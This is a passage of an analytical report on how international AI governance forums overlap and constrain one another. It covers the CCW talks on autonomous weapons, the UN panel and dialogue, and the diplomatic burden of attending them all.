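People link the forums more firmly than shared phrases do. Amandeep Singh Gill was the first chair of the CCW's expert group and later the UN's technology envoy, whose office supported the advisory body that recommended the panel and the dialogue in 2024. UNIDIR, which trained delegates at the CCW, opened a centre on AI, peace and security in 2026 and held an event in November on the centre's first six months (UNIDIR, 2026). Bengio moved among the newer forums, from the Bletchley report to the UN panel and then to the Security Council, where he had already spoken in 2025.

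### Limits drawn around the older forums

An existing process can narrow a new one. In its 2024 resolution on military AI, the General Assembly asked governments for their views with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", because the CCW was dealing with those. Governments likewise confined the UN panel and dialogue to civilian AI. A ministry may use a commercial model to write letters while an army uses the same model to sort targets, but the panel's mandate covers only the civilian use. Guterres ignored this limit when he opened the dialogue and repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons.

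The narrowing is documented, but it is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks. Dividing the work keeps bodies from repeating each other, and Pratt's research suggests that overlap does less harm when institutions do different jobs. The division would be harmful if the CCW remained deadlocked and governments used it as a reason to keep the subject out of the newer bodies indefinitely.

Russia made a stronger version of the argument at the Security Council's first AI meeting in 2023. Its delegate said that the subject needed years of expert discussion and that this was already under way on specialised platforms. The Council still held further meetings on AI.

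New forums can also hold back older ones. Campaigners feared that the American declaration on military AI would give governments a voluntary alternative to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Austria endorsed the declaration and kept leading the push for a treaty, which suggests that a government can support both. Governments already reluctant to accept a treaty may well have found the declaration a convenient substitute, but none has said so on record.

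### Who can attend them all

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN advisory body's final report, contains the best-known count of overlap in participation. It covers seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the Council of Europe's drafting talks and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Of the UN's 193 members, seven had taken part in all of them and 118 in none.

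The figure of 118 is striking, but it is partly a result of the method. One of the seven initiatives belongs to the G7, so only G7 members could take part in all seven, and all of them did. The count measures who was invited, not how much attendance costs. A 2025 study of more than a hundred AI institutions found little division of labour among them, which suggests that a government invited everywhere would hear many of the same discussions several times.

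The summer of 2026 gives some idea of the burden on delegations. Within about six weeks, officials could attend the G7 summit in France, then the UN dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society in Geneva, and then China's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Holding the three Geneva events in the same week saved on flights, but all three were in session on 7 July, so a delegation of one had to choose between them. Direct measurements of this burden are scarce, and the best evidence remains testimony like Angela Kane's about small missions at the CCW.

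Forums created for AI have added to the diplomatic workload. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement for China's new World AI Cooperation Organization in July, with no Western and few African members, while the American-led Pax Silica partnership on chips and supply chains had 24 signatories after its June summit. Several participants in the Brookings discussion worried that the two would further divide AI governance into rival camps. They also doubted that the UN would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on specific issues. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies.
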